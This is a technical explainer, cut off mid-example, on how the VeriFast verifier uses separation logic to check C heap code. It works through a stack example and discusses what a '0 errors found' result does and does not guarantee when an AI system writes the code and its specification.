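# Certifying AI-written heap code with VeriFast when the specification must itself be trusted

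## Heap errors, contracts and separation logic

VeriFast is a program verifier. It takes source code and a description of what the code should do, and tries to prove that every possible execution fits the description. If it succeeds, it prints "0 errors found". It handles C, Java and Rust, and its strength is code that manages memory through pointers, as operating systems, device drivers and network services do. Bart Jacobs, Jan Smans and Frank Piessens have developed it at KU Leuven in Belgium since 2008, according to VeriFast's reference manual for Rust. They still call it a research prototype on the project's page. The notable proofs they list include the memory safety of a Linux keyboard driver and the absence of several run-time errors in a mock-up of the code on Belgium's electronic identity card.

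Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a C library. The system returns a file containing the code, a contract for each function (what callers must ensure, and what the function guarantees on return) and the hints that VeriFast needs to complete its proof. VeriFast reports no errors. Whoever decides whether to use the library in a product has to know what that report guarantees. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied part of this set-up in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*. They gave language models 303 C functions and asked for the annotations that VeriFast would need to verify them.

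*Featherweight VeriFast* (Vogels, Jacobs and Piessens, 2015) states the guarantee for C and Java. Barring bugs in the tool, no execution of the program makes an illegal memory access, runs into a data race, or violates the contracts of its own functions or of the libraries it calls. The definition of an illegal access is the same for every program, but what counts as a contract violation depends on the contracts, which in this case the AI wrote.

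### What goes wrong on the heap

The heap is the memory that a C program requests while it runs. The program asks for a block with `malloc`, reaches it through a pointer and gives it back with `free`. C itself does not check that the program uses the block properly in between. The main errors are:

- **Use after free:** the program reads or writes a block it has already given back, which may by then serve some other purpose.
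- **Double free:** the program gives back the same block twice, which can corrupt the allocator's records.
- **Out-of-bounds access:** the program reads or writes beyond the edge of a block.
- **Null dereference:** the program follows a pointer that leads nowhere, for instance because `malloc` found no memory and returned null.
- **Leak:** the program loses track of a block without freeing it.
- **Data race:** two threads access the same location without synchronisation, and at least one of them writes.

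Memory safety means that no execution reads, writes or frees memory that the program is not allowed to use at that moment. A leak wastes memory but does not break this rule.

These errors are old but still cause serious harm. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks out-of-bounds writes fifth, use after free seventh, out-of-bounds reads eighth, null dereferences thirteenth and heap buffer overflows sixteenth. Use after free has 14 entries in the catalogue of vulnerabilities with known attacks, more than any other weakness on the list except operating-system command injection, which has 20.

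Testing is a poor way to find heap errors. *Verifying purely unsafe Rust programs with VeriFast* (Jacobs, 2025) starts with a program that allocates a record for a bank account and stores 5 in its balance field. The program works as long as memory is available, but when memory runs out, the allocator returns null and the program writes to memory it was never allocated. A test suite would expose the error only if it exhausted memory at exactly that point, and even then, errors of this kind often cause odd behaviour elsewhere instead of a clean crash.

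### Triples, ownership and "and separately"

VeriFast's contracts derive from a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in the 1960s. A Hoare triple `{P} C {Q}` consists of a command C, a precondition P on the state before C runs and a postcondition Q on the state afterwards. For example, `{x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}` is a true triple.

Separation logic extends Hoare's system to programs with a heap. In the version that Reynolds (2002), in *Separation Logic*, sets out, a state has two components: a store, which maps variables to values, and a heap, which maps a finite set of active addresses to values. Allocation activates addresses and freeing deactivates them. Any attempt to read, write or free an inactive address aborts the execution. The triple `{P} C {Q}` then holds if, from every state that satisfies P,

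- no execution of C aborts, and
- every execution of C that terminates ends in a state that satisfies Q.

Use after free, double free and null dereference all cause an abort here, and every valid triple rules out aborts, even `{P} C {true}`, whose postcondition places no constraint on the result. Valid triples also rule out overruns. An access past the end of a block may land on another active address and not abort, but the allocator can place blocks anywhere and the triple covers all its choices. Under some of them the neighbouring address is inactive, so the access aborts.

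The definition does not require termination, so a command that loops forever satisfies any postcondition, because it never reaches a final state in which Q could fail. Reynolds also defines a stronger triple that requires termination. VeriFast's introduction for Rust uses the weaker reading for function contracts, where the postcondition must hold in any state in which the function returns. VeriFast can also prove termination, but it must be specified as an additional property.

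Separation logic describes the heap with points-to assertions. `x ↦ v` holds of a heap that consists of exactly one cell, at address x, with content v; `x ↦ –` leaves the content unspecified. VeriFast writes `↦` as `|->`, as in `a->balance |-> 5`. *Foundational VeriFast* (Jacobs, 2026) explains the assertion as a claim of ownership, meaning that whoever holds it knows what the cell contains and may also use the cell. This ownership exists only in the proof, and the running program keeps no record of it.

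The separating conjunction `P * Q` combines two such claims. It holds of a heap if the heap can be split into two parts with no address in common, where P holds of one part and Q of the other. O'Hearn (2019), in a review also titled *Separation Logic*, pronounces the star "and separately". The star differs from ordinary "and" in that `x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1` is never true, because the two parts can't share a cell. So `x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 2` implies that x and y are different addresses.

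In VeriFast the star becomes `&*&`. A small C function with its contract looks like this:

```c
void copy_balance(struct account *from, struct account *to)
//@ requires from->balance |-> ?b &*& to->balance |-> _;
//@ ensures from->balance |-> b &*& to->balance |-> b;
{
    to->balance = from->balance;
}
```

The pattern `?b` names the field's value on entry so that the postcondition can refer to it. The `&*&` requires the two accounts to be distinct, so no verified caller can pass the same account twice, although doing so would be harmless at run time. The contract's author excluded this case, perhaps without noticing.

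### Why ordinary conjunction fails, and the frame rule

A function usually touches a small part of memory, and its caller needs to know that everything else stayed the same. Hoare's logic had a rule for this, the rule of constancy: if C assigns to none of the variables in R, then R can join both the precondition and the postcondition by ordinary "and" (∧). With pointers the rule is wrong. Reynolds shows this with a command that writes 4 to the cell at address x, for which `{x ↦ –} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4}` holds. Adding the fact that y points to 3 gives

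```
{x ↦ – ∧ y ↦ 3}  [x] := 4  {x ↦ 4 ∧ y ↦ 3}
```

The command changes a memory cell but assigns to neither x nor y, so the rule of constancy permits the step. But x and y may hold the same address, in which case the write replaces the 3 that y points to with a 4. (With Reynolds's strict points-to, they must hold the same address, because ∧ makes both assertions describe the same single-cell heap.) Replacing ∧ with the star makes the triple true, because the precondition then rules out equal pointers.

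O'Hearn's frame rule generalises the repair:

```
from    {P} C {Q}
infer   {P * R} C {Q * R}
provided that C modifies no variable occurring free in R
```

The rule is sound because `{P} C {Q}` holds only if C can run without aborting on any heap that satisfies P. The starting heap splits into a part that satisfies P and a part that satisfies R. C can run on the P part alone, so it uses no other cells except those it allocates itself. Running it on the whole heap therefore leaves the R part unchanged.

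The side condition deals with variables, which the star does not separate. For example, the command `y := x` satisfies `{x ↦ 5} y := x {x ↦ 5}`. If the frame rule could add `y ↦ 3` to both sides, the result would be false, because y equals x after the assignment and `x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 3` would require two separate cells at one address.

The work this saves is clearest with linked structures. Reynolds considers a loop that reverses a list in place, moving nodes from a list i to a list j. The loop malfunctions if the two lists share a node, so in ordinary logic its invariant needs an extra clause stating that only the null value is reachable from both. If the program also has a third list that the loop should leave alone, the invariant needs another clause excluding any sharing with i or j. In separation logic, stars between the lists rule out all of this sharing. The proof of the loop need not mention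 the third list, because the frame rule adds it afterwards.

The rule for freeing memory is `{x ↦ –} free(x) {emp}`, where `emp` describes the empty heap. It removes the points-to assertion for x, so a proof can't justify a later read or a second `free`. The logic also prevents leaks, because `P * Q` does not imply P and a proof therefore can't discard a cell that the function owns. The function must free the cell or pass it on through its postcondition. VeriFast also tracks each allocated block as a unit with a `malloc_block` assertion, which Fan and colleagues describe as an aid to detecting leaks. For threads, O'Hearn's concurrent version of the logic gives each thread its own separate part of the heap. This rules out races, because two threads can't both own a cell unless it is in two separate parts of the heap at once, which is impossible.

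The logic took shape over about three years. Reynolds credits the initial idea of the separating conjunction to early work by Rod Burstall. He described it explicitly in lectures in the autumn of 1999, as part of an extension of Hoare's logic that he later called flawed. Soon afterwards he and, independently, Samin Ishtiaq and Peter O'Hearn found a version in which an assertion that is true of some memory stays true when more memory is added. This version suits languages with garbage collection, which Reynolds had assumed. It can't be used to check that a C program has freed its memory, because an assertion that memory is empty would have to stay true when memory is added. Ishtiaq and O'Hearn also presented a variant without this property, which could handle explicit deallocation. O'Hearn then proposed the frame rule, and Hongseok Yang proved that the simple one-cell rules, together with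 the frame rule and a few others, are enough to derive every true triple about the basic memory commands.

### Code, contracts and proof annotations

VeriFast reads its annotations from specially marked comments, so the C compiler ignores them. Contracts, together with the definitions that give them meaning, specify what VeriFast must prove. The comments also contain proof annotations, which help VeriFast complete the proof.

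Fan and colleagues illustrate the mixture with `append_tail`, a function that adds a node holding a given value to the end of a linked list. They count 16 lines of program code and 34 of specification. Only two of the 34 are the function's contract, which consists of the precondition `llist(head)` and the postcondition `llist(result)`. Another five define `llist` and a helper, `lseg`. Both are predicates, which are named descriptions of a piece of memory. The `lseg` predicate is recursive and describes a list segment as either empty or a node followed by another segment in separate memory. The other 27 are proof annotation. They include an invariant for the loop that walks to the end of the list, a lemma that joins two adjacent segments, and a long series of `open` and `close` commands that unfold and refold the predicates where the proof needs their contents.

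The seven-line contract that VeriFast checked `append_tail` against is weak. It requires a well-formed list and guarantees one, but the value to be appended does not appear in it, so a function that returned `head` unchanged would also satisfy it.

Memory safety differs from functional correctness, which means that the code computes the results its users want. Both can be proved with the same logic and the same tool, but functional correctness needs predicates that record more. In O'Hearn's binary tree example, the predicate `tree(root)` describes the tree's cells but not their data, which is enough to prove that a procedure for deleting the tree touches only the tree's own memory. Specifying a copy procedure requires a predicate `tree(τ, root)` that relates the memory to a mathematical tree τ. The postcondition can then require two separate structures in memory that both represent τ.

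VeriFast's own documentation contains list reversal in both styles. In *Foundational VeriFast*, Jacobs gives the function a contract of the `append_tail` kind, which says only that it takes a list and returns a list, so a function that reversed nothing would also pass. The VeriFast introduction for Rust instead uses a predicate `Nodes(n, nodes)`, which links the memory at `n` to a mathematical list of node addresses, and its postcondition is `Nodes(result, reverse(nodes))`. This specifies the result, but its meaning depends on the definition of `reverse`, a recursive function on mathematical lists that is itself an annotation. If that definition were wrong, VeriFast would check the code against the wrong specification and could still report no errors. The tool's library supplies the definition of `reverse`, but there is no ready-made equivalent for a scheduler or a file cache, and the AI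 that writes the code would probably write that definition too.

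## How VeriFast checks a function

VeriFast checks one function at a time against that function's contract. The example below, a small stack of integers, is adapted from an exercise in a student's online notes, Dan's Brain's *VeriFast*. The stack is a record that points to the first node of a linked list. Pushing a value adds a node at the front, popping removes the front node and returns its value, and disposing frees all the stack's memory.

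```c
struct node  { int value; struct node *next; };
struct stack { struct node *head; };

/*@
predicate nodes(struct node *n, int count) =
    n == 0 ?
        count == 0
    :
        0 < count &*&
        n->value |-> _ &*& n->next |-> ?next &*&
        malloc_block_node(n) &*& nodes(next, count - 1);

predicate stack(struct stack *s, int count) =
    s->head |-> ?head &*& malloc_block_stack(s) &*&
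    0 <= count &*& nodes(head, count);
@*/

void stack_push(struct stack *s, int value);
//@ requires stack(s, ?count);
//@ ensures stack(s, count + 1);

int stack_pop(struct stack *s);
//@ requires stack(s, ?count) &*& 0 < count;
//@ ensures stack(s, count - 1);

void stack_dispose(struct stack *s);
//@ requires stack(s, _);
//@ ensures emp;
```

The predicate `nodes(n, count)` describes a list of `count` nodes that starts at `n`. If `n` is null, the list is empty and `count` is 0. Otherwise, a function that holds the predicate owns the first node's two fields and, in separate memory, a list of `count - 1` nodes. It also holds the assertion `malloc_block_node(n)`, which `free` requires. A function that held only the two fields could read and write the node but not free it, which is the right restriction for a node in the middle of an array.

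These contracts cover memory safety and the number of elements but not the stored numbers, because the underscore in `n->value |-> _` leaves the values unspecified.

### Running code on symbols

Vogels and colleagues use a program that builds a linked list of the numbers from 0 to 99,999,999 and then frees it. Each execution is long, and in their simplified language there are infinitely many, because the allocator may put each node at any free address. VeriFast covers all of them by running the code on symbols that stand for arbitrary values. Smans, Jacobs and Piessens (2013), in *VeriFast for Java*, describe the state of such a run as three records:

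- The **symbolic store** maps each local variable to a symbol or an expression over symbols.
- The **symbolic heap** is a collection of heap chunks, each of which is one piece of memory the function currently owns, such as `s->head |-> h` or `nodes(h, count)`.
- The **path condition** is the list of facts that hold on the current path, such as `0 < count`.

Two operations connect this state to the contracts. To *produce* an assertion, VeriFast adds its chunks to the heap and its facts to the path condition. To *consume* an assertion, VeriFast removes matching chunks from the heap and must prove the assertion's facts from the path condition.

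VeriFast starts checking a function with an empty heap, an empty path condition and a fresh symbol for each parameter. It produces the precondition, runs the body statement by statement, and consumes the postcondition at each return. If any chunks remain in the heap after that, it reports a leak.

### Popping an element, line by line

Here is the body of `stack_pop`, with the symbolic heap after each line. The symbol `h` stands for the address of the first node, `v` for its value and `t` for the address of the next node.

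```c
int stack_pop(struct stack *s)
//@ requires stack(s, ?count) &*& 0 < count;
//@ ensures stack(s, count - 1);
{
    // heap: stack(s, count)

    //@ open stack(s, count);
    // heap: s->head |-> h, malloc_block_stack(s), nodes(h, count)

    struct node *n = s->head;
    // heap: unchanged; the store now maps n to h

    //@ open nodes(n, count);
    // heap: s->head |-> h, malloc_block_stack(s),
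    //       h->value |-> v, h->next |-> t, malloc_block_node(h),
    //       nodes(t, count - 1)

    int value = n->value;
    // heap: unchanged; the store now maps value to v

    s->head = n->next;
    // heap: s->head |-> t, malloc_block_stack(s),
    //       h->value |-> v, h->next |-> t, malloc_block_node(h),
    //       nodes(t, count - 1)

    free(n);
    // heap: s->head |-> t, malloc_block_stack(s), nodes(t, count - 1)

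    //@ close stack(s, count - 1);
    // heap: stack(s, count - 1)

    return value;
    // heap: empty, once VeriFast has consumed the postcondition
}
```

The precondition gives the function a single chunk, `stack(s, count)`. To read `s->head`, VeriFast needs a chunk for that field, but that chunk is still inside the predicate. The `open` command replaces the predicate with its definition, so the read succeeds and leaves the field's chunk in place.

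Opening `nodes(n, count)` splits the run in two because the definition has two cases. In one, `h` is null and `count` is 0. This contradicts `0 < count` from the precondition, so no real execution can get there and VeriFast drops the path. In the other, `h` is not null, and the heap gains the chunks of the first node. Without `0 < count` in the contract, VeriFast would keep the null-pointer path, and verification would fail at the read of `n->value`.

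A write replaces the content of a chunk. The assignment to `s->head`, for example, changes it from `h` to `t`. Freeing the node removes both field chunks and the `malloc_block_node` chunk. The `close` command then reverses `open` by consuming the body of the predicate and producing the predicate. This requires VeriFast to prove `0 <= count - 1`, which follows from `0 < count` because `count` is an integer.

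If the code omits `free(n)`, the check still succeeds up to the return, but the node's three chunks are left over and VeriFast reports a leak. The annotation language also has a `leak` command that deliberately discards a chunk, so a program that uses it can pass and still lose memory.

### Allocation and calls

Pushing an element adds an allocation, which can fail:

```c
void stack_push(struct stack *s, int value)
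//@ requires stack(s, ?count);
//@ ensures stack(s, count + 1);
{
    //@ open stack(s, count);
    struct node *n = malloc(sizeof(struct node));
    if (n == 0) abort();
    n->value = value;
    n->next = s->head;
    s->head = n;
    //@ close nodes(n, count + 1);
    //@ close stack(s, count + 1);
}
```

VeriFast checks two paths after the call to `malloc`. If `n` is null, the heap gains nothing. Otherwise, it gains `n->value |-> _`, `n->next |-> _` and `malloc_block_node(n)`. The null path ends at `abort()`, which never returns. Without that line, VeriFast would continue along the null path to `n->value = value`, find no chunk for the field and report an error. Jacobs uses a bank-account program with the same mistake to show the limits of testing. VeriFast detects the mistake without the program having to run out of memory.

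The proof of `stack_push` uses the fact `0 <= count` from the `stack` predicate, even though a list can't have a negative length. Closing `nodes(n, count + 1)` requires `0 < count + 1`, and VeriFast can't derive that from the chunk `nodes(h, count)` while the chunk is closed.

When a function calls another, VeriFast ignores the body of the called function. It consumes the precondition and produces the postcondition. Take a caller that holds `stack(s, 0)`:

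```c
stack_push(s, 5);        // heap: stack(s, 1)
int x = stack_pop(s);    // heap: stack(s, 0)
```

A second pop would fail, because its precondition would require `0 < 0`. An assertion that `x` equals 5 would also fail, although it is true, because the contract of `stack_pop` does not constrain the return value. A version that always returned 0 would satisfy the same contract. Smans and colleagues make the same point with a method for the maximum of two integers. Its first contract has the postcondition `true`, so a caller that uses the method twice to find the maximum of three integers cannot be verified until that postcondition is strengthened.

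For the stack, the stronger contract needs a predicate that records a list of values instead of a count. Dan's Brain also has this version, in which pushing turns `stack(s, values)` into `stack(s, ints_cons(value, values))`, where `ints_cons` puts an element at the front of a mathematical list, and popping returns the front element. The C statements are the same in both versions.

VeriFast handles each call using the called function's contract, so it runs each function body only once per path, however many callers the function has. Recursive functions need no special treatment, because VeriFast uses the contract for the recursive call too. However, a mistake in a contract affects every caller.

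### A loop with a planted error

Disposing of the stack requires a loop. The version below has a use-after-free bug because it frees a node and then reads the node's `next` field.

```c
void stack_dispose(struct stack *s)
//@ requires stack(s, _);
//@ ensures emp;
{
    //@ open stack(s, _);
    struct node *n = s->head;
    while (n != 0)
    //@ invariant nodes(n, _);
    {
        //@ open nodes(n, _);
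        free(n);
        n = n->next;        // use after free
    }
    //@ open nodes(n, _);
    free(s);
}
```

If the allocator has not yet overwritten the block, the read returns the right pointer and the program works, so tests may miss the error.

VeriFast can't run the loop once for every possible length of list, so it relies on the loop invariant, an assertion that must hold before each iteration. On reaching the loop it consumes the invariant `nodes(n, _)` and sets aside the chunks that remain, here `s->head |-> h` and `malloc_block_stack(s)`. It then gives each variable that the loop changes a fresh symbol (say `m` for `n`), produces the invariant again for the new symbols, and splits the run into one path through the body and one path past the loop. The body starts with only the chunks in the invariant:

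```
start of the body        nodes(m, c)        path condition: m != 0

after open nodes(n, _)   m->value |-> v, m->next |-> t,
                         malloc_block_node(m), nodes(t, c - 1)

after free(n)            nodes(t, c - 1)

n = n->next              needs a chunk m->next |-> _
                         there is none: VeriFast reports an error
```

The check fails at the read, one statement after the `free`. The call to `free` was legal, but it consumed the chunk that the read needs. Adding another annotation can't make the program verify. Opening `nodes(t, c - 1)` would give a chunk for `t->next` if there is another node, but to use that chunk for the read, VeriFast would have to prove that `t` and `m` are the same address. They are different addresses because the separating conjunction keeps the rest of the list apart from the first node.

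The repair is to read the pointer while the function still owns it:

```c
        //@ open nodes(n, _);
        struct node *next = n->next;
        free(n);
        n = next;
```

At the end of the body, the store maps `n` to `t` and the heap is `nodes(t, c - 1)`, which matches the invariant `nodes(n, _)`. VeriFast consumes that heap chunk, finds nothing left over and ends the path, having covered lists of every length in one run of the body.

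On the path past the loop, `n` is null and the two stored chunks return to the heap. The chunk `nodes(m, c)` also remains. It describes an empty list, which occupies no memory, but VeriFast counts it as a chunk until the last `open` unfolds it into the fact `c == 0`. Without that `open`, VeriFast reports a leak in a program that leaks nothing. An error message can thus mean that the program is wrong or only that the proof lacks a hint. VeriFast stops at the first error and displays the symbolic states that led to it, so the author can step through them as in a debugger.

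### Lemma functions

Some proofs need an argument by induction, which VeriFast won't find by itself. Suppose a function counts the elements of the stack by walking along the list. Halfway through, it has passed some nodes and still has others ahead, and its invariant must keep ownership of both parts. Dan's Brain describes the passed part with a second predicate, `lseg(first, last, count)`, a segment that runs from `first` up to but not including `last`. When the walk reaches the end, the function holds `lseg(head, 0, count)`, while its postcondition asks for `nodes(head, count)`. The two assertions describe the same memory, but for VeriFast they are unrelated names. A lemma function connects them:

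```c
/*@
lemma void lseg_to_nodes(struct node *n)
    requires lseg(n, 0, ?k);
    ensures nodes(n, k);
{
    open lseg(n, 0, k);
    if (n != 0) lseg_to_nodes(n->next);
    close nodes(n, k);
}
@*/
```

A lemma looks like a C function inside a comment, and VeriFast checks it by the same symbolic execution. Its body is a proof that the precondition implies the postcondition. The recursive call, which serves as the induction hypothesis, converts the rest of the segment, and the `close` adds the first node. Calling the lemma in a program replaces one chunk with the other at that point.

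VeriFast checks two more things about lemmas. They must have no side effects, because the compiler ignores comments. A lemma that wrote to memory would change the symbolic heap while the real memory stayed as it was. Lemmas must also terminate. Without that rule an author could write

```c
/*@
lemma void anything()
    requires true;
    ensures false;
{
    anything();
}
@*/
```

The body of `anything()` obtains `false`, the lemma's postcondition, by calling the lemma itself. After a call to `anything()`, the path condition would be contradictory, VeriFast would drop the path as impossible, and any function that made the call would pass. VeriFast's Rust reference describes how the tool prevents this for lemmas that recurse over a data structure. VeriFast tags the chunks that come from opening the lemma's first chunk with a smaller size and uses these sizes to verify that the recursion ends.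 In `lseg_to_nodes`, the recursive call passes on a segment that came from the `open`, so the recursion must end.

### What goes to the solver

VeriFast handles the chunks itself and leaves questions about data to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true. In `stack_pop`, the solver must confirm that `count == 0` contradicts `0 < count`, and that `0 < count` implies `0 <= count - 1`. When VeriFast looks for a matching chunk, the solver also decides whether two expressions represent the same address or number.

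A complete list of such questions for one small function appears in work by Wils and Jacobs (2021), in *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast*, who made VeriFast export each successful run for rechecking in the proof assistant Rocq. Their function sets `x` to 32767, subtracts 1 while `0 < x`, and returns `x`. The invariant is `0 <= x` and the postcondition is `result == 0`. With the symbol ς for the value of `x` in the loop, the solver must prove:

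```
before the loop    0 ≤ 32767
in the body        from 0 ≤ ς and 0 < ς:       ς - 1 fits in an int

0 ≤ ς - 1
after the loop     from 0 ≤ ς and not 0 < ς:   ς = 0
```

VeriFast does not use the starting value 32767 after the first line. Its single pass through the loop body covers the 32,767 real iterations and iterations from larger values that no execution reaches. Covering these extra iterations does not make the check unsound, but it is why VeriFast can reject a correct program whose invariant is too weak.

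Sources differ on which solver VeriFast uses by default. The wiki overview *VeriFast* names Redux, which is built into the tool, while Fan and colleagues used Z3 and call that the default. Users can select the solver with the `-prover` command-line option, and their choice affects what they have to trust.

### The annotation burden

VeriFast does little proof search and never backtracks, so its running time is short and predictable. The author has to supply in annotations what a search would otherwise find. In `stack_pop`, five lines of annotation accompany five statements. The ratio is higher in `append_tail`, the list-append example from Fan and colleagues, at 34 lines to 16. The fully annotated programs in their dataset average 43 lines of code and 81 lines of specification, and the longest specification is 600 lines.

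VeriFast can infer some `open` and `close` steps, including one in the list-append example, but Fan and colleagues judge that tools of this kind can't eliminate them entirely. In *Software verification with VeriFast*, a set of notes on a 2014 paper by the tool's developers, Reid reports that the developers expected verifiers that search more, such as VCC, to need fewer annotations but have less predictable search times.

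### Industrial case studies, 2011–2014

The developers' early studies show how much work it took people to annotate existing code. The largest program was an open-source clone of the Java Card software on Belgium's electronic identity card. *The Belgian Electronic Identity Card* (Philippaerts, Vogels and colleagues, 2011) reports a proof that the program never dereferences a null pointer, never goes outside a buffer and uses the card's transactions correctly, but leaves full functional correctness to future work. A software engineer new to VeriFast, with experts on hand, needed roughly 20 working days, including the time to learn the tool.

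A card can lose power at any moment, so a program should change its permanent data only inside a transaction, which either completes or has no effect. To enforce this, the proof used fractional ownership, in which a function that holds only a fraction of a chunk can read it but not write to it. The applet's main method normally holds a half share of the applet's permanent data. The contract of `beginTransaction` supplies the other half, and the contract of `commitTransaction` takes it back and requires the data to satisfy the applet's consistency conditions. VeriFast therefore rejects any write outside a transaction.

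Verifying the clone uncovered 25 places where a power cut could leave the data inconsistent, because its programmers had not used transactions. It also uncovered seven possible out-of-bounds operations, three null dereferences and three faulty casts. A specialist spent about five days on a smaller commercial applet, which had already been verified with another tool, and found errors there too, including four misused transactions. Philippaerts and colleagues concluded that the earlier tool was unsound or that its users had applied it unsoundly.

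The other two programs were in C. One was a network management component for embedded Linux, and its proof covered safety errors such as illegal memory accesses. The other was the Linux driver for simple USB keyboards. In *Verification of usbkbd*, Penninckx, Mühlberg and colleagues report a proof that holds for any number of threads and keyboards, however long the driver runs. They found two bugs, and the driver's maintainer accepted both fixes.

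| Program | Language | Lines of code | Lines of annotation | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity card clone | Java Card | 1,004 | 802 | 38 |
| Commercial applet | Java Card | 251 | 205 | several |
| Network management component | C | 429 | 450 | 41 |
| USB keyboard driver | C | 329 | 822 | 2 |

The figures for the C programs' code and annotations come from Reid, who gives only 684 lines of annotation for the identity card. Later work on inferring annotations may explain the lower number. Of the driver's 822 lines of annotation, Reid, in *Sound formal verification of Linux's USB BP keyboard driver*, counts 769 as reusable contracts for kernel interfaces and 53 as other annotation. VeriFast checks the driver in about a second, but it assumes these contracts are correct, and the driver's verifiers warned that the contracts could contain mistakes.

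These studies mostly concern safety, but a later industrial proof also covers correct behavior. The FreeRTOS project, which maintains an operating system kernel for small devices, documents VeriFast proofs that its queue implementation is memory safe and thread safe and behaves as a queue should, for queues of any length.

### What a pass leaves open

An ordinary contract does not require termination, so `stack_pop` would still pass if someone inserted `while (1) /*@ invariant true; @*/ {}` before its return. VeriFast checks that a C function terminates only if its contract includes a `terminates` clause.

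VeriFast also does not check running time or resource use. A pop that first walked through the whole list a thousand times would satisfy the same contract. `stack_push` passes although it stops the entire program when memory runs out, which may be unacceptable in a device driver. A recursive `stack_dispose` would also pass, even though a list of a hundred million nodes could exhaust the call stack, because VeriFast does not count stack frames when it symbolically executes a call.

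VeriFast verifies each C function that has a contract, according to its documentation on C files, *C Translation Units*. A C function without a contract therefore goes unchecked, and the success message for the file does not cover it. For Rust functions not marked `unsafe`, VeriFast generates a contract.

Command-line options can also narrow the result. With `-disable_overflow_check`, it holds only if the program's arithmetic never overflows, and with `-allow_assume`, only if every `assume` command in the annotations is true. Smans and colleagues turn overflow checking off for most of their Java tutorial, which keeps the examples simple. For C, other options set language rules, such as whether signed integers may wrap around and whether the program may convert freely between pointer types. If the compiler follows stricter rules than VeriFast did, the proof may not apply to the compiled program.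 A Rust result holds only for the processor architecture and build configuration that VeriFast used. Anyone who accepts a "0 errors found" result from another person or an AI system needs the exact command line along with the annotated files.

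## What must be trusted besides the specification

The trusted base of a verification result is everything that must be right for the result to be true and that the verification itself does not check. For VeriFast, this includes about 30,000 lines of the tool's own OCaml code, which nobody has formally verified, as Jacobs points out in *Foundational VeriFast*. The message "0 errors found" means that this code ran to completion without detecting a problem. In proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean, a small kernel checks every step of a proof, so only the kernel has to be right, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. People often describe formal verification in general this way, but VeriFast in normal use produces no proof for a kernel to check.

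A verifier is sound if every program it accepts satisfies its contracts. The developers aim for soundness, but VeriFast's Rust reference warns that unknown bugs are "almost certainly present in the tool". VeriFast's Rust tutorial also mentions a few known reasons why the tool may wrongly report success, and the developers record them on the project's issue tracker under the label `unsoundness`. Anyone deciding whether to accept AI-written code can compare that list with the language features the code uses.

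### Which bugs matter

A bug in a verifier undermines its guarantee only if it makes the verifier accept a program it should reject. If VeriFast crashes or rejects a correct program, the user loses time but does not end up accepting bad code.

An error in the SMT solver could lead VeriFast to accept incorrect code in two ways. If the solver wrongly confirmed that two expressions stand for the same address, VeriFast could let a function write to memory it does not own. If it wrongly found a contradiction on a path, VeriFast would stop checking that path. In `stack_pop`, such a mistake in the non-empty case would lead VeriFast to report success without checking the code that reads and frees the node. Running the same file with both Redux and Z3 guards against a mistake in one solver, though the same OCaml code generates the queries for both.

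Other assumptions are part of VeriFast's OCaml code. Wils and Jacobs give the example of integer division in their 2021 report. VeriFast concludes that `n / d` fits in an `int` if `n` and `d` do, except when `d` is 0 or when `n` is the smallest `int` and `d` is -1, which would give one more than the largest `int`. The rule is correct, but VeriFast never checks a proof of it. Many such rules make up VeriFast's own version of C, and a result is useful only if that version agrees with the compiler's.

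### A proof of the algorithm

*Featherweight VeriFast*, the 2015 article by Vogels and colleagues, proves that the core method is sound, meaning that if symbolic execution of a program succeeds, no real execution accesses unallocated memory. The theorem concerns a toy language with routines, loops, `malloc` and `free`. The language's memory cells hold integers of any size, its addresses have no upper limit, and it has no threads or function pointers. The proof goes through an intermediate kind of execution that uses contracts and loop invariants but not symbols.

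Vogels and colleagues also defined a slight variant of the algorithm in Rocq, then called Coq, and had Rocq check its soundness proof. This variant is a small working verifier. Anyone with Coq 8.4 can use the files they published to run it on a toy program and get either "ok" or an error message.

The proof rules out basic flaws in the design, such as one pass through a loop body with fresh symbols failing to cover every iteration. But the tool that people download is a separate program written in OCaml, and nobody has proved that it behaves like the Rocq definition. The tool also has to handle far more than the definition does, including threads, function pointers and C's many integer types.

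Later proofs cover more of the theory but have the same limitation. *VeriFast's separation logic* (Jacobs, 2025) gives the first soundness proof for VeriFast's higher-order ghost code, meaning proof annotations that take other proof annotations as arguments. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) does comparable work for Verus, another verifier for Rust. These theorems are about a verifier's rules, so a bug in the verifier could still make it apply them wrongly.

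### Verifiers inside a proof assistant

The C verifiers VST and RefinedC and the Rust verifier RefinedRust run inside Rocq, and each successful verification produces a proof that Rocq's kernel checks. Researchers call such tools foundational. *Corten* (2026) describes a newer foundational tool for Rust, also called Corten.

*Bringing Foundational Verification to Real-World Rust Code* (Gäher, Lafeychine and colleagues, 2026) extends RefinedRust and applies it to about 600 lines of memory-management code from ACE, an IBM security monitor that isolates virtual machines. The user annotates the Rust code. A frontend translates the code into Radium, a formal model of Rust in Rocq, and generates the theorem to prove. An automated procedure in Rocq attempts the proof, and the user completes whatever it leaves open. A bug in the automation cannot produce a false theorem, because Rocq's kernel would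 reject the proof.

Besides the kernel, Gäher and colleagues include in RefinedRust's trusted base the frontend, the accuracy of Radium, and the part of the Rust compiler that decides which implementation of an interface a call refers to. They expect most translation bugs to cause type errors in Rocq, which would stop the verification. For a closed program, a whole program with its main function and no unverified callers, a further theorem gives a safety proof that depends only on the model of Rust, not on RefinedRust's interpretation of types.

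Verification inside Rocq is slower and takes more effort. Jacobs objects that building a verifier there constrains the user interface and rules out fast SMT solvers. Gäher and colleagues ported seven small programs to RefinedRust from Creusot, a Rust verifier that uses such solvers, and RefinedRust took between 7 and 86 times as long to verify them. A program about knight's tours on a chessboard needed 635 seconds instead of 7.5, and 59 lines of proof instead of 2. The comparison did not include VeriFast, which also usually verifies small programs in seconds. The difference in speed matters for an AI system that revises its annotations after every failed attempt, because it may call the verifier hundreds of times.

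A kernel also cannot correct a wrong model of the language. Tas and Jacobs (2026), in *Towards verifying unsafe Rust programs against Rust's pointer-aliasing restrictions*, discuss a case in which the compiler relies on more than memory safety:

```rust
let mut balance = 10;
let p = &mut balance as *mut i32;
unsafe { *p = 20; }
balance = 30;            // ends p's permission to access balance
unsafe { *p = 40; }      // undefined behaviour
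```

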